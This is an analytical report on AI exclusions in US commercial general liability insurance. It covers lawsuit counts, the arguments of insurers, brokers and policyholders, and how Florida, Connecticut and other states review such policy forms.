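Insurers and brokers often point to the growth in AI lawsuits. The most quoted figures come from Hill and Pocock's *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a Gallagher Re report written in association with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, a startup that sells AI insurance. US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% from 2021 to 2025, and the total since 2020 passed 700, according to Risk & Insurance. Growth was 137% in the last year, up from 59% the year before.

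These percentages are large partly because the starting number was small. CSIS describes the 978% as growth in the cumulative total, which would mean a rise from about 65 lawsuits to about 700. A cumulative total also cannot fall, even if plaintiffs file fewer suits each year.

Testudo compiles its data with software that scans US litigation records, according to Ross (2026). Other counts vary widely because they include different kinds of cases. Wolfe Research estimated that plaintiffs filed about 800 consumer AI-related lawsuits against US businesses in 2025, up 140% from 2024, according to CSIS. The consulting firm J.S. Held had tracked only 426 cases in total by mid-2026. AAP (2026) reported that the firm had counted 73 new cases so far that year, or 86% of its total for all of 2025, which implies about 85 cases in 2025. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026) gives 94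 for that year. All of these counts are rising, but their figures for 2025 differ almost tenfold.

Few of the suits seem to concern injuries that a CGL policy covers. Patent and copyright suits make up about 23% of the cases in the Gallagher Re report, and another 10.2% are "personal injury" claims, the report's term for privacy violations and misuse of personal data, not physical harm. Coverage B insures some privacy claims, but many CGL policies exclude those over disclosure of personal data.

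Many of the defendants are AI developers. OpenAI is a defendant in 71 cases, more than 40% of those AI Law Wiki counted. A copyright suit against OpenAI costs a plumber's insurer nothing, so the growth in lawsuits is weak evidence about the risk of insuring ordinary businesses.

Ross reported that several lawsuits allege ChatGPT encouraged users to take their own lives. J.S. Held's data for the second quarter of 2026 included product liability claims over generative AI outputs, which had hardly appeared in the first quarter. Similar suits against businesses that use chatbots could lead to claims under Coverage A.

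There is less evidence of paid claims. In a worldwide Gallagher survey of businesses and insurance professionals, one in five of the insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year. Just over half of those clients were fully covered for the loss, according to Souter's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change*. The survey counted respondents with an affected client, so it does not measure how often businesses have such losses or what they cost.

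Gallagher's survey report named cyber, product, employment practices and professional liability as the kinds of insurance most likely to face AI claims. Of these, only product liability overlaps much with an ordinary CGL policy. The report also predicted that insurers would not change their wording across the market without a significant surge in claims or litigation. It came out in February 2026, a month after ISO's exclusions became available, which suggests that ISO acted in anticipation of claims. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross that insurers were already paying claims for a risk "they don't really understand", but did not say how many claims.

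### Excluding AI instead of refusing the business

Lam argues that exclusions can keep insurance available. Without them, Lam told Carrier Management, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk".

Suppose a chain of garden shops lets a chatbot advise customers on mixing pesticides. An underwriter can estimate how many customers will slip on a wet floor, but not how many will be poisoned by following the chatbot's advice. Without an exclusion, the underwriter might refuse to insure the chain or charge a premium based on the worst case. With the CG 40 47 exclusion, the chain would lose coverage for the chatbot's advice but could still insure itself against falls and fires.

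The argument is much weaker for a plumber who uses a chatbot to draft emails. Most insurers would insure the plumber without the exclusion, so adding it removes coverage without making any other coverage available. The case for an optional exclusion therefore depends on underwriters using it selectively. Lam did not know how many insurers had adopted the forms.

Competition may discourage insurers from attaching the exclusion to every policy. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Carrier Management that aggressive exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive now that AI is part of most business operations. McMullin expects some insurers to cover AI for an additional premium instead.

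### Are AI errors just ordinary negligence?

The main objection to these exclusions is that most AI errors are ordinary negligence, which CGL policies already cover. A neighbor hurt by a collapsing deck can sue the contractor whether an AI tool or a person made the mistake in the plans. Contractors kept their liability coverage when they moved from paper drawings to design software. Eskins, an insurance specialist, similarly told S&P Global (2023) that it was "inappropriate" to impose a wholesale exclusion because a client might use generative AI.

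Chubb, one of the insurers that asked to exclude AI, accepts part of this objection. Its guide for corporate insurance buyers, *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, explains that AI is more than a new category of risk because it "significantly reshapes existing insured perils". But the guide gives four reasons why AI losses can differ from earlier ones. Incidents can develop faster than a company can respond, one error can repeat across many transactions, it can be hard to explain why a system acted as it did, and businesses depend more on their vendors.

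An insurer could therefore reply that the contractor's pencil error affects one deck, while the same error in a popular AI tool could affect thousands by different contractors. Older design software could also have a bug that affected many users, but its developer could usually trace it to a line of code and fix it. It is harder to find out why a generative model gave bad advice, or to be sure an update has fixed the problem.

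Insurers may also recover less from AI vendors. An insurer that pays a claim can usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, such as the maker of a defective fryer. AI vendors' standard contracts typically limit their liability to 12 months of fees, according to Risk & Insurance. If a contractor pays $1,200 a year for an AI tool and its insurer pays $1 million for an injury the tool caused, the contract might limit the insurer's recovery to $1,200.

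These replies are more convincing for faults that many businesses share than for isolated mistakes. CGL premiums already include the cost of contractors' human errors. If AI tools replace some of those errors with a similar number of their own, the insurer's costs stay about the same. The insurer needs more premium only if AI makes losses more frequent or severe.

An insurer worried mainly about shared faults could use a narrower exclusion. Chubb has agreed to cover certain AI-related incidents while excluding any event that could cause widespread, simultaneous losses, according to Tom's Hardware. CG 40 47 excludes both a single injury from a chatbot's bad advice and thousands of injuries from a fault in the underlying model.

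## The case against broad exclusions made by policyholders and brokers

Insurance brokers and lawyers for policyholders object mainly to the breadth of AI exclusions. They also say that businesses may not notice an exclusion at renewal, and that no other insurance replaces the lost coverage. These complaints need separate answers, because a narrower exclusion could still go unnoticed, and a business that reads a broad one carefully may still find no replacement.

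The critics generally don't accuse insurers of bad faith. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, a law firm's alert to business clients, describes the change as "not malicious or a money grab". Lyons calls it "a rational response to real uncertainty" that could still start a new generation of disputes. The critics have their own interests, since coverage lawyers earn fees from such disputes and clients may sue a broker who misses an exclusion.

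### What Marsh proposed

On October 15, 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, told investors that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle said Marsh was not trying to "poke insurers". He wanted to discuss how AI might change the risks businesses face and how losses from AI could accumulate. He noted that there had been very few claims so far.

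Nick Studer, who runs the company's Marsh Risk business, said that in many cases AI is an "elaboration or an evolution of an existing risk or peril" and no one can separate it from the other causes of a loss. Marsh opposes excluding these risks because exclusions would lead to disputes and gaps in coverage. He said other AI risks expose flaws in existing insurance, which insurers could fix by adapting their products. Studer was not certain that any AI risk is entirely new to insurance, but was open to the possibility.

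By this reasoning, CG 40 47 mostly excludes the wrong losses, because a CGL policy pays only for familiar kinds of harm. But losses from familiar harms can still be correlated. Doyle's interest in how losses accumulate suggests that Marsh takes this concern seriously, though he proposed no wording to address it.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a guest article on the OECD's AI policy blog, proposes another alternative. Insurers would cover AI losses on condition that businesses manage the risk, for example by testing their systems and planning for incidents. This could reduce careless use, but it would be less effective against a fault in a widely used model, which a restaurant or roofer has no practical way to detect.

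### Claims with little connection to AI

One objection to broad exclusions is that almost any claim may soon have some arguable connection to AI, because businesses use it in marketing, customer service, logistics, hiring and forecasting, according to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*. Shumaker points out that AI is already part of Microsoft Office and of software that summarizes calls or reviews contracts. A business may therefore use AI without having decided to adopt it.

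Shumaker also argues that a business considers what harm occurred, while an insurer with an AI exclusion considers whether AI contributed to it. If customers slipped on wet floors in two shops, the owners would see two identical accidents. But if one shop had used a chatbot to draft its cleaning schedule, its insurer might look into whether the schedule left the floor wet.

*“A-Eye” on Coverage*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Jones Day, warns that insurers may use vague wording to deny claims in which AI was only incidental. Hopkins, an insurance specialist quoted by Insurance Day, said AI often amplifies traditional risks, so an insurer would find it difficult to apply broad exclusions across all its policies.

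*Policyholders Should Negotiate To Limit AI Exclusions At Renewal* (2026), an article by lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler that the consumer group United Policyholders republished, gives the most extreme example. In this hypothetical, a client sues a professional firm for malpractice, and the insurer denies the claim because the firm had used AI to make its marketing materials. The example assumes an exclusion for any claim "in any way connected to" AI. Policyholder Pulse quotes similar wording from a real Hamilton Insurance Group exclusion, which applies to claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI. ISO's phrase "arising out of" gives an insurer less support for such a denial, because the malpractice did not result from the marketing.

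Gallagher offers a more realistic test of the ISO form, using a shop drawing, which shows how to make and install a building component. An AI tool introduces an error, the contractor's staff approve the drawing, and the structure later fails. Gallagher warns that the insurer may deny the claim despite the human review. AI did contribute to this loss, so the exclusion would apply much as written. The objection is that the contractor's staff also made an ordinary mistake, which the policy would otherwise cover.

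Insurers reply that the ISO forms are optional and that they can choose a narrower one. The Big “I” reports that some insurers exclude only personal and advertising injury, which would leave the shop drawing claim covered. But the insurer makes that choice, so a business that doesn't want the exclusion has to persuade its insurer to leave it out or find another insurer.

Studer's point about causes also gives insurers an argument for broad wording. If no one can separate AI from the other causes of a loss, an exclusion that applied only when AI was the main cause would be hard to use, because the parties would dispute how much AI had contributed. Broad wording avoids some of those disputes, but it also denies policyholders cover for losses that AI only partly caused.

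Lowenstein Sandler's lawyers expect insurers to narrow their AI exclusions eventually. They say insurers first wrote overly broad exclusions for Covid-19, cryptocurrency and the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS, then adjusted them over time. Later changes would not help a business whose loss occurs under an early version.

### What businesses learn at renewal

Shumaker warns that a business owner may believe a renewed policy offers the same protection as last year's when the insurer has excluded AI losses or set a lower limit for them. The change may be on one page among many. Rosanes reports that large construction companies employ risk managers who watch for such changes, while smaller contractors depend on their brokers.

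*The End of 'Silent AI'?*, written for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, describes changes that are harder to spot than a new exclusion. An insurer may revise the main policy form or narrow a definition, so that a policy that never mentions AI covers fewer AI losses. Fenwick calls this "quiet" erosion and warns that policyholders may discover it only when they make a claim. The paper focuses on cyber, E&O, D&O and employment insurance. ISO's CGL exclusions are easier to find because each is a separate form with generative AI in its title.

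Insurers can reasonably say that an AI exclusion makes the limits of coverage clearer than a policy that doesn't mention AI. Shawn Ram of the cyber insurer Coalition said that "clarity is essential" because older wording can leave AI coverage uncertain, according to Lerner's April 2026 Business Insurance article, *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*. But a clear exclusion doesn't help an owner who never opens the policy, and an insurer could also provide clarity by stating that AI losses are covered.

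Policyholders also object to paying the same premium for less coverage. Fenwick reports that some insurers are raising premiums or asking more questions about AI, while others exclude it. Joe Lam replies that insurers never charged for AI risk. His argument is convincing for losses that AI adds, but less so for losses that would have happened anyway.

Suppose a contractor pays $10,000 a year and the insurer expects $6,000 in claims, including $1,200 from planning mistakes. The contractor starts using generative AI for half the planning and makes as many mistakes as before. An AI exclusion could remove $600 of expected claims while the premium stays at $10,000. If AI doubled the mistakes in that half of the work, the exclusion could remove $1,200 of expected claims, only $600 of which would be new. In both cases, the insurer would expect to pay $5,400, which is $600 less than before the contractor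 used AI.

Premiums based on past claims should eventually fall if exclusions reduce what insurers pay. But that could take years, and an insurer might use the savings to cover rising costs elsewhere.

### Contracts that require liability insurance

An AI exclusion can cause problems for a business even if no one is hurt. According to Gallagher, construction contracts usually require the contractor to carry liability insurance, and many project owners and public agencies assume that a standard ISO policy gives broad protection for injuries and property damage. Most of these contracts do not mention AI. A contractor could therefore accept a new exclusion at renewal and breach a contract without knowing it.

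For example, a school district might require a contractor building a gymnasium to keep coverage at least as broad as the standard ISO CGL form. Halfway through the project, the contractor's insurer renews the policy with CG 40 47 attached. The contractor could argue that the policy is still standard, since ISO also wrote the exclusion. The district could answer that the standard form has no AI exclusion unless an insurer adds one. Both may miss the exclusion if they check only a certificate of insurance, which typically shows the type of policy and its limits but not every exclusion.

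If an AI-assisted drawing leads to an injury, the contractor may have to pay the injured person without help from the insurer. The district could also claim damages for the contractor's failure to keep the required insurance, and a CGL policy does not ordinarily cover those damages.

General contractors often rely on subcontractors' insurance to pay for accidents the subcontractors cause, so an exclusion in a steel fabricator's policy can leave the general contractor exposed even if its own policy has no exclusion. Gallagher adds that an exclusion could affect whether a contractor qualifies to bid on a project, especially for public agencies with strict insurance requirements. It gives no example of a contractor losing work for this reason, so the warning is based on the wording of contracts.

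Owners and contractors can deal with this problem more easily than with most of the others, because they can specify in the contract whether an AI exclusion is acceptable. A contractor can also ask the insurer to remove an optional form. Existing contracts are harder to fix because both sides would have to agree to a change mid-project.

### Injured people and small businesses

Liability insurance protects the business that buys it and improves injured people's chances of compensation. Cohen Seglias warns that small and mid-sized construction firms may face greater exposure to claims by others if insurers widely adopt the generative AI exclusion. Its concern is for the builders, but the people they injure could lose more if their claims go unpaid.

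Suppose a small fabricator uses an AI tool to choose the bolts for a balcony. The balcony falls on a passerby, who wins $900,000 in court. An ordinary CGL policy with a $1 million limit would pay the full amount. If CG 40 47 removes that coverage and the fabricator has only $80,000 in assets, the passerby may recover less than a tenth of the award. The fabricator would also have to pay its own lawyers, perhaps from the same $80,000. A large construction company could pay the award itself, so the exclusion matters most to people injured by small businesses.

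The passerby might be able to sue others, such as the general contractor, the building's owner or the AI vendor, but would have to show that the one they sued was legally responsible. A limit on liability in the vendor's contract with the fabricator would not normally bind the passerby. Shumaker's warning about vendor contracts concerns the fabricator, which could be left "holding the bag" if the vendor limits its liability and the insurer excludes AI.

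Insurers could answer that the same is true of any exclusion, including those for pollution. The law requires most drivers to carry liability insurance to protect the people they injure, but it does not generally require a business to buy a CGL policy. Lam's argument about availability also applies. If an underwriter would otherwise refuse to insure the fabricator, the exclusion leaves people injured in accidents unrelated to AI better off. If the underwriter would have insured the fabricator anyway, the exclusion removes the passerby's protection without giving anyone else more.

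No one yet knows how often this will happen. The small number of claims that Doyle mentioned suggests that few victims have gone unpaid so far.

### Whether other insurance replaces the coverage

Critics would have less to object to if businesses could easily buy back excluded coverage. John Farley of Gallagher told Lerner that if insurers exclude AI, "we're going to have to figure out where this exposure should be covered". Contractors may have no easy replacement. Trades Coverage found no separate policy from an admitted insurer that replaces the excluded coverage, according to Rosanes, whereas businesses could already buy cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber risks.

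A company with several kinds of insurance may still not be fully covered for an AI loss. Fenwick describes a "gap risk" in which each policy covers part of the loss, the exclusions overlap, and no policy covers the whole. Separate AI insurance products exist, but Fenwick considers them early-stage and not yet widely adopted.

Independent Agent gives the insurers' answer: "When exclusions arise, new markets open." It cites Testudo, which designed a policy for generative AI liability in response to the new CGL exclusions. This is consistent with Trades Coverage's finding, which concerned only contractors and admitted insurers. But a business may have to buy a second policy, possibly without the protection of a state guaranty fund, to regain coverage that its original policy used to include.

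Some of the new coverage is also for different losses from those excluded. According to Lerner, Axa XL's addition to its cyber insurance insures generative AI developers against tampering with their training data, certain copyright problems and breaches of the European Union's AI Act. Coalition covers fraud that uses deepfakes. Neither would replace the fabricator's lost coverage for the passerby's injury.

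### Insurers that hold back

Some insurers have at least partly sided with the critics. Intact, a large Canadian insurer that also sells specialty insurance in the United States, has refused to use broad AI exclusions. An unnamed US insurer withdrew its exclusion after brokers objected, which suggests that brokers can influence insurers directly. Without the company's name, however, readers cannot check state filings to see whether the exclusion had reached any policies.

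Kara Higginbotham, who heads professional liability and cyber insurance at Zurich North America, said that changing policy language for AI is unnecessary in most cases, Lerner reported. Higginbotham does not oversee CGL policies, so the comment doesn't show whether Zurich would use ISO's forms. Greg Eskins of Marsh said in the same article that the market had been restrained in both excluding AI and expressly covering it.

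These examples support the insurers' argument that competition will limit the use of exclusions. Insurance Journal reported that Alana McMullin of Lathrop GPM thinks policyholders may have considerable influence through the policies they choose and the terms they negotiate. But McMullin expects insurers to quickly add some version of an AI exclusion to most kinds of coverage.

Competition works best for businesses that notice an exclusion and can choose among several insurers. A large manufacturer with a broker and a good claims record can ask for offers that don't include the exclusion, but a roofer whom most insurers decline may have to accept whatever terms it is offered. Insurers that keep covering AI could also face adverse selection, which would give them a reason to charge more or add an exclusion later.

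## How Florida, Connecticut and other states review policy exclusions

State reviewers mainly check that a policy form complies with the law and doesn't mislead buyers, and some states let insurers use many commercial forms without any review. State approval of an AI exclusion therefore doesn't usually mean that an official considered whether businesses should lose the coverage.

People who follow the filings disagree about how to interpret the approvals. According to the Big “I”, an Insuraviews presenter thought regulators viewed the exclusions as "a standard risk management tool rather than a restriction of coverage". The presenter noted that states had refused very few of them, although new kinds of exclusion usually meet more resistance. LaPorte, in *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, describes the same approvals as permission to "strip" AI damages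 out of corporate coverage.

The low number of refusals supports the presenter's view only if regulators read the forms and could legally refuse them for being bad for policyholders. State filing laws give reason to doubt both conditions.

### What a state insurance department checks

Florida's insurance regulator may disapprove a form only on grounds that the state's Insurance Code lists. Four of the grounds in the Florida Senate's *Grounds for disapproval* (2023) could apply to an AI exclusion in a commercial liability policy:

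- The form violates the code.
- It contains inconsistent, ambiguous or misleading clauses, or exceptions that "deceptively affect the risk" the policy appears to cover.
- Its title or headings are misleading.
- An important part of it is practically illegible.

Florida's regulator has broader powers over some other kinds of insurance. It must disapprove a residential property or health insurance form with "unfair or inequitable" provisions, and a health insurance form whose benefits are unreasonable for the premium. Neither test applies to a contractor's liability policy, so a reviewer can't reject CG 40 47 on the grounds that it leaves the contractor with too little coverage for the price.

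CG 40 47 would probably pass the four tests that apply. Its title names generative AI, and a buyer who reads it can see that it removes coverage. A reviewer might reasonably object that ISO doesn't define "responses", but ISO could fix that by adding a definition, and the reviewer would never have to decide whether excluding generative AI was a good idea.

A legislature can ban an exclusion by subject. Florida's list, for example, requires the regulator to disapprove a form that excludes coverage for HIV infection or AIDS, but it has no such rule for AI.

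Connecticut also applies a legal test. Under its statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, the insurance commissioner must disapprove any policy or endorsement that does not comply with the law and give reasons.

These tests leave out most of what insurers and policyholders argue about. An insurer does not have to show that AI losses are hard to price, that one faulty model could lead to thousands of claims, or that a business could buy the missing coverage elsewhere.

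### One filing from submission to decision

Insurers send most of their forms to the states through the shared System for Electronic Rate and Form Filing (SERFF). Florida has its own system, I-File. Procedures differ between states, but the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Bulletin PC-62* (2008) sets out a typical sequence.

Suppose an insurer submits its own version of CG 40 47 to Connecticut on September 8, 2025. The insurer has replaced ISO's definition of generative AI with "any artificial intelligence that produces output" and added a sentence stating that it has no duty to defend any suit that mentions AI.

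The insurer must include a list with the form's name, number and edition date, and indicate whether the change is optional and whether it will affect premiums. The insurer must also indicate whether each change in coverage broadens it, restricts it or alters it in some other way. Because the insurer has altered an ISO form, it must mark and explain every difference from the version the state approved.

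An AI exclusion clearly counts as a restriction of coverage, so a Connecticut examiner will see it described as one in the filing. Regulators there are therefore unlikely to regard the exclusions as anything else, though they may still find them acceptable.

Connecticut's regulations, reproduced in Justia's *Filing procedure*, also generally require a memorandum describing the changes. In that memorandum, an insurer might make remarks like AIG's comments on generative AI in its Illinois filing, which PYMNTS reported. Lawyers may later quote such remarks in court when arguing over what an exclusion means.

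Department staff first check whether the filing is complete, and reject it without review if anything is missing. This filing is complete, so it goes to an examiner. On September 19 the examiner sends the insurer a notice of deficiency, which many states call an objection letter. The examiner objects that the definition is too vague and that the sentence about defense goes too far.

The insurer has 15 business days, until October 10, to respond. It restores ISO's definition and deletes the sentence about defense, and the examiner approves the amended form. The public record shows one approval, although the state refused to accept the insurer's first version.

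If the insurer had missed the deadline without an extension, the department would have treated the filing as withdrawn. If the insurer had obviously disregarded Connecticut law, the department would have disapproved the form outright, but the insurer could then have corrected it and submitted it as a new filing. The department can therefore raise many objections while disapproving few forms.

Many states also have a "deemer" rule, under which the law treats a form as approved if the regulator does not decide by a deadline. Approval under this rule does not show that the regulator found the form acceptable. The Big “I” notes that insurers may file early to start the review period, even if they aren't ready to use the form.

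### Connecticut: file and use, with some lines exempt from review

Connecticut is a file-and-use state, so insurers must file commercial forms before issuing them but don't have to wait for approval. *Bulletin PC-62* ties the right to use a form to a 45-day period that starts when the insurer files it. In the example above, that period would end on October 23.

The department acknowledged in the same bulletin that some insurers were "reluctant to take advantage" of file and use. Their caution makes sense because the commissioner can disapprove a form at any time, even after an insurer has attached it to thousands of policies. This may explain why the state approves many forms even though it doesn't require approval.

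Connecticut's insurance department goes further and does not normally review filings for some kinds of commercial insurance, though insurers must still submit them. The exemption began as a way to deal with a backlog, which fell from 3,500 filings when Thomas Sullivan became commissioner in 2007 to about 2,500 by February 2008, according to Insurance Journal (2008). Dawn McDaniel, a department spokeswoman, said most of the exempt filings were for complicated coverages with relatively few buyers, who typically consulted a lawyer.

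The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Bulletin PC-63-01* (2009) expanded the exemption and extended it until further notice. To use it, an insurer must have an officer certify that the filing complies with Connecticut law and that the department has not disapproved it before. The department audits some of these filings. If it finds a violation, the insurer has to correct the form and reissue the affected policies.

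The exempt lines included crime, credit, flood and boiler insurance. They also included umbrella and excess policies that either follow the terms of the policy beneath them or sit above a policy with limits of at least $1 million. The exemption did not cover ordinary CGL policies or filings by organizations such as ISO.

Connecticut may therefore treat two AI exclusions from the same insurer differently. Suppose an insurer excludes generative AI from a builder's CGL policy with a $1 million limit and from the umbrella policy above it. The CGL endorsement is open to ordinary review, but the umbrella endorsement needs only an officer's certification. This difference matters because many of the generative AI exclusions that Insuraviews counted were for umbrella and excess policies.

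#### The 2024 change for claims-made policies

Unlike an occurrence policy, a claims-made policy generally covers claims made against the business during the policy period. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Bulletin PC-71* (2012) added most claims-made policies to the exempt list, except those for medical professionals.

Commissioner Andrew Mais reversed that decision on July 3, 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Claims Made Commercial Lines Filings Now Subject to Scrutiny in Connecticut*. The department had examined a sample of claims-made filings and found that some insurers had left out wording that Connecticut requires on cancellation, on acts before the policy began, or on the policyholder's right to report claims after the policy ends. All claims-made forms now need a full review.

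D&O and employment practices policies are usually claims-made, so Connecticut would now fully review an exclusion like Berkley's PC 51380. The change does not affect an exclusion in an occurrence-based CGL policy. It probably doesn't affect most umbrella exclusions either, since both groups of umbrella policies were on the 2012 list and the only removal Insurance Journal reported was of claims-made policies.

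The department's findings also show that certification does not always ensure compliance. An officer of each insurer that used the exemption had to certify that its forms complied with Connecticut law, yet some forms lacked wording the law required. Insurance Journal did not report how many forms the department sampled, so the error rate is unknown.

### Florida: insurers can file commercial forms for information only

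Section 627.410 of Florida's Insurance Code sets out the state's ordinary process for approving forms. An insurer must file a form at least 30 days before using it, and the regulator can extend its review by up to 15 days, according to Public.Law's *Filing, approval of forms*. If the regulator does nothing in that time, the law treats the form as approved. The regulator can later withdraw approval for cause.

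Insurers don't need Florida's approval for most commercial forms. Section 627.4102, in the Florida Senate's *Informational filing of forms* (2025), exempts all property and casualty forms except those for workers' compensation and personal insurance. The insurer instead submits the form through the state's I-File system 30 days before using it, with a notarized certification.

The insurer's president, chief executive, general counsel or the employee responsible for the filing must sign the certification. The signer declares that the insurer has "thoroughly and diligently reviewed" the form and that the form complies with Florida law. The signer also acknowledges that the regulator will disapprove the form if it does not comply.

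As a general rule, commercial forms in Florida are "exempt from prior approval", according to the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation's *Property and Casualty Form Filings*. An insurer can therefore introduce an AI exclusion for commercial general liability (CGL) policies there without asking for approval. The regulator publishes checklists to help insurers certify their forms, but warns that the lists may not contain every requirement.

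Florida's section 627.410 prohibits an insurer from using a form unless the regulator has approved it or the insurer has filed it under section 627.4102. An insurer can therefore legally use a certified exclusion filed under section 627.4102 even though Florida has not approved it.

If the regulator discovers that a certified form breaks the law, it can still require the insurer to go through ordinary review, and the 30-day period starts when it notifies the insurer. Where Florida law requires a notice of a change in policy terms at renewal, the insurer must include that notice in its filing and give a sample to the policyholder's agent. An agent who reads it can warn the client about a new AI exclusion.

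### What the high totals in Florida and Connecticut reflect

Some of the approvals in Florida's high total may have followed ordinary review, which section 627.4102 lets an insurer choose even when it could certify the form. Others may have occurred by default when the deadline passed. The total may also include informational filings, if whoever compiled it counted every accepted filing as an approval.

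Under any of these explanations, Florida's total is little evidence of the state's view of AI exclusions. Its legislature created the informational filing in 2013, nine years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to replace an earlier order that had exempted certain forms from review. The process is the same whether an insurer excludes AI, pollution or trampoline injuries.

Connecticut's total is somewhat better evidence because an examiner there is more likely to have read a CGL exclusion and may have asked the insurer to change it. But the examiner would have been checking whether the form complied with state law. The total may also include umbrella exclusions that nobody reviewed.

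Regulators in both states had ways to resist AI exclusions. Connecticut's commissioner can end the exemptions at any time, as Mais did for claims-made policies, and Florida's regulator can call in a certified form that breaks the law. A regulator alarmed by the exclusions could have looked for legal defects in them or asked lawmakers to act. The approvals are consistent with officials tolerating the exclusions, but they are much weaker evidence that officials examined the insurers' case and agreed with it.

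### Maryland, New York and Minnesota

In Maryland, the third state with a high total, a form cannot take effect until 30 working days (about six weeks) after filing unless the commissioner authorizes an earlier date or the state's deemer rule applies, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *General Filing Requirements for Property and Casualty Insurers*. The insurer must also explain whether a change to an existing form broadens or narrows coverage. Maryland's approvals are therefore more likely than Florida's to have followed a review, though some may have come by default.

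Maryland does not review the forms that insurers use for many larger businesses. The filing law published by the Maryland General Assembly defines an "exempt commercial policyholder" as one that pays at least $25,000 a year in commercial property and casualty premiums and meets two further criteria. According to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Commercial Insurance Commissions* (2018), insurers do not have to file policy forms for these businesses. The business must certify that it qualifies.

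A hotel group that pays $200,000 a year in premiums could therefore receive an AI exclusion that no Maryland official has seen, while an admitted insurer could not use the same unfiled form for a bakery that pays $4,000. The rule protects smaller businesses, which are less likely to have a lawyer or risk manager read their policies, but only to the extent that state review would catch a problem.

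New York's law is stricter as written. Section 2307 of its Insurance Law generally prohibits insurers from using a property or casualty form until the state's financial regulator approves it or 30 days pass without a disapproval. The regulator can disapprove a form for being misleading or contrary to public policy.

The public policy ground gives New York more room than Florida to consider an exclusion's effects. A reviewer could ask, for example, whether the people a business injures would still have a realistic chance of compensation. Approval after such a review would be better evidence that a regulator found the exclusion acceptable. But New York also lets insurers use a form by default after a deadline, and lets specially licensed insurers sell some large or unusual policies without the usual form approval.

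The objection letters would show what reviewers asked about. Milliman, an actuarial consulting firm, has studied regulators' objections to home insurance filings. It downloaded filings that insurers submitted to California, New York and Texas between January 2020 and June 2023, used machine learning to group the objections by topic, and had lawyers, former regulators and actuaries check the groups. States often have stricter rules for home insurance, so the results can't be applied to AI exclusions, but the same method could show whether reviewers questioned the need for those exclusions or only their wording.

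According to Rosanes, Trades Coverage searched SERFF and Florida's I-File and found at least one AI exclusion record in every state except Minnesota.

The Trades Coverage data do not establish that Minnesota has banned AI exclusions. ISO announced that it was submitting its general liability revision in all states, so Minnesota should have received at least that filing. The state may have refused or delayed the forms, but its records may also be missing from the data, or Trades Coverage may have counted only filings by individual insurers. The search also left out surplus lines insurers.

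### Why states rejected some AI exclusions

Regulators did object to some of the exclusions. Insuraviews' presenters gave four reasons, which the Big “I” listed without naming the states or insurers involved:

- The exclusion was too broad.
- The form defined generative AI inadequately or not at all.
- The form limited the insurer's duty to defend, which regulators often see as an "overreach".
- The exclusion conflicted with new state laws on AI.

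A Florida reviewer could call an exclusion for any claim "involving AI" ambiguous or misleading if the policy does not define AI. The exclusion could apply to a spelling checker or to a robot that welds car doors, so a buyer could not tell which losses the policy still covered. ISO's forms define generative AI, which probably helped them avoid this objection.

Regulators' legal review of an exclusion's breadth can also affect how much coverage a business keeps. If a state makes an insurer replace "involving AI" with "arising out of generative AI", a policyholder whose robot injures someone may still have coverage, although the insurer can still exclude claims arising out of generative AI.

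The objection about defense concerns a separate benefit of liability insurance, the insurer's duty to defend the policyholder against lawsuits. Suppose a customer sues a hardware shop over a fall and also claims, without evidence, that the shop's chatbot gave unsafe advice. Under an ordinary CGL policy, the insurer would usually have to defend the whole suit because the policy might cover part of it. If a clause removed the duty to defend any suit mentioning AI, the shop might have to pay its own lawyers even though AI had nothing to do with the fall.

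The conflict with state AI laws is harder to interpret. A law that regulates how businesses use AI does not normally require an insurer to pay for the resulting losses, so a policy can exclude those losses without conflicting with the law. The conflict would be clearer if a state required a business to carry insurance for its AI systems, or if a law and a policy defined AI in incompatible ways. The Big “I” did not identify the laws that led to these objections.

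The presenters reported that states had disapproved less than 1% of the filings. Most objections probably ended with the insurer amending or withdrawing the form. The presenters did not rule out regulators later demanding more specific language, perhaps after seeing how insurers use the exclusions to deny claims.

### What regulators have said in public

No state insurance commissioner appears to have issued a bulletin or held a hearing specifically on AI exclusions in 2026. Regulators have written more about insurers' own use of AI. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0003-26* (2026), dated June 12, reminds insurers that decisions affecting consumers must comply with insurance law even when AI makes or supports them. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) also addresses insurers' use of AI in its AI bulletin and in *Artificial Intelligence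 and State Insurance Regulation* (2026).

Regulators' silence makes it hard to tell what they think of the exclusions. They may consider the forms routine, as Insuraviews' presenter believed. They may also have no legal reason to comment until an exclusion breaks a rule or policyholders complain about denied claims.

Connecticut has issued guidance on other disputed exclusions. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Property & Casualty (PC) Bulletins* page lists a bulletin on terrorism exclusions from January 3, 2002, less than four months after the September 11 attacks. As of March 2026, the page listed no bulletin on AI exclusions. The department's *Commercial Lines* filing guidance includes notices on mold coverage and on policies in which defense costs reduce the limit, but none on AI.

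The state also set conditions when it allowed a terrorism exclusion in commercial fire insurance in 2004. Insurers could use the exclusion only if the policyholder had rejected coverage under the federal terrorism insurance program, according to Claims Journal (2004). They also had to notify the policyholder and reduce the premium to reflect their expected savings.

A similar rule for AI would address two of the policyholders' complaints, that businesses may not notice the exclusion and that they pay the same premium for less coverage. But the terrorism exclusion came from a state law, Public Act 04-140, and changed a standard fire policy whose terms the state prescribes. A CGL policy has no comparable legal minimum, so Connecticut's legislature would probably have to pass a law before the department could require insurers to discount policies that exclude AI.

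## What the approval rates and filing counts measure

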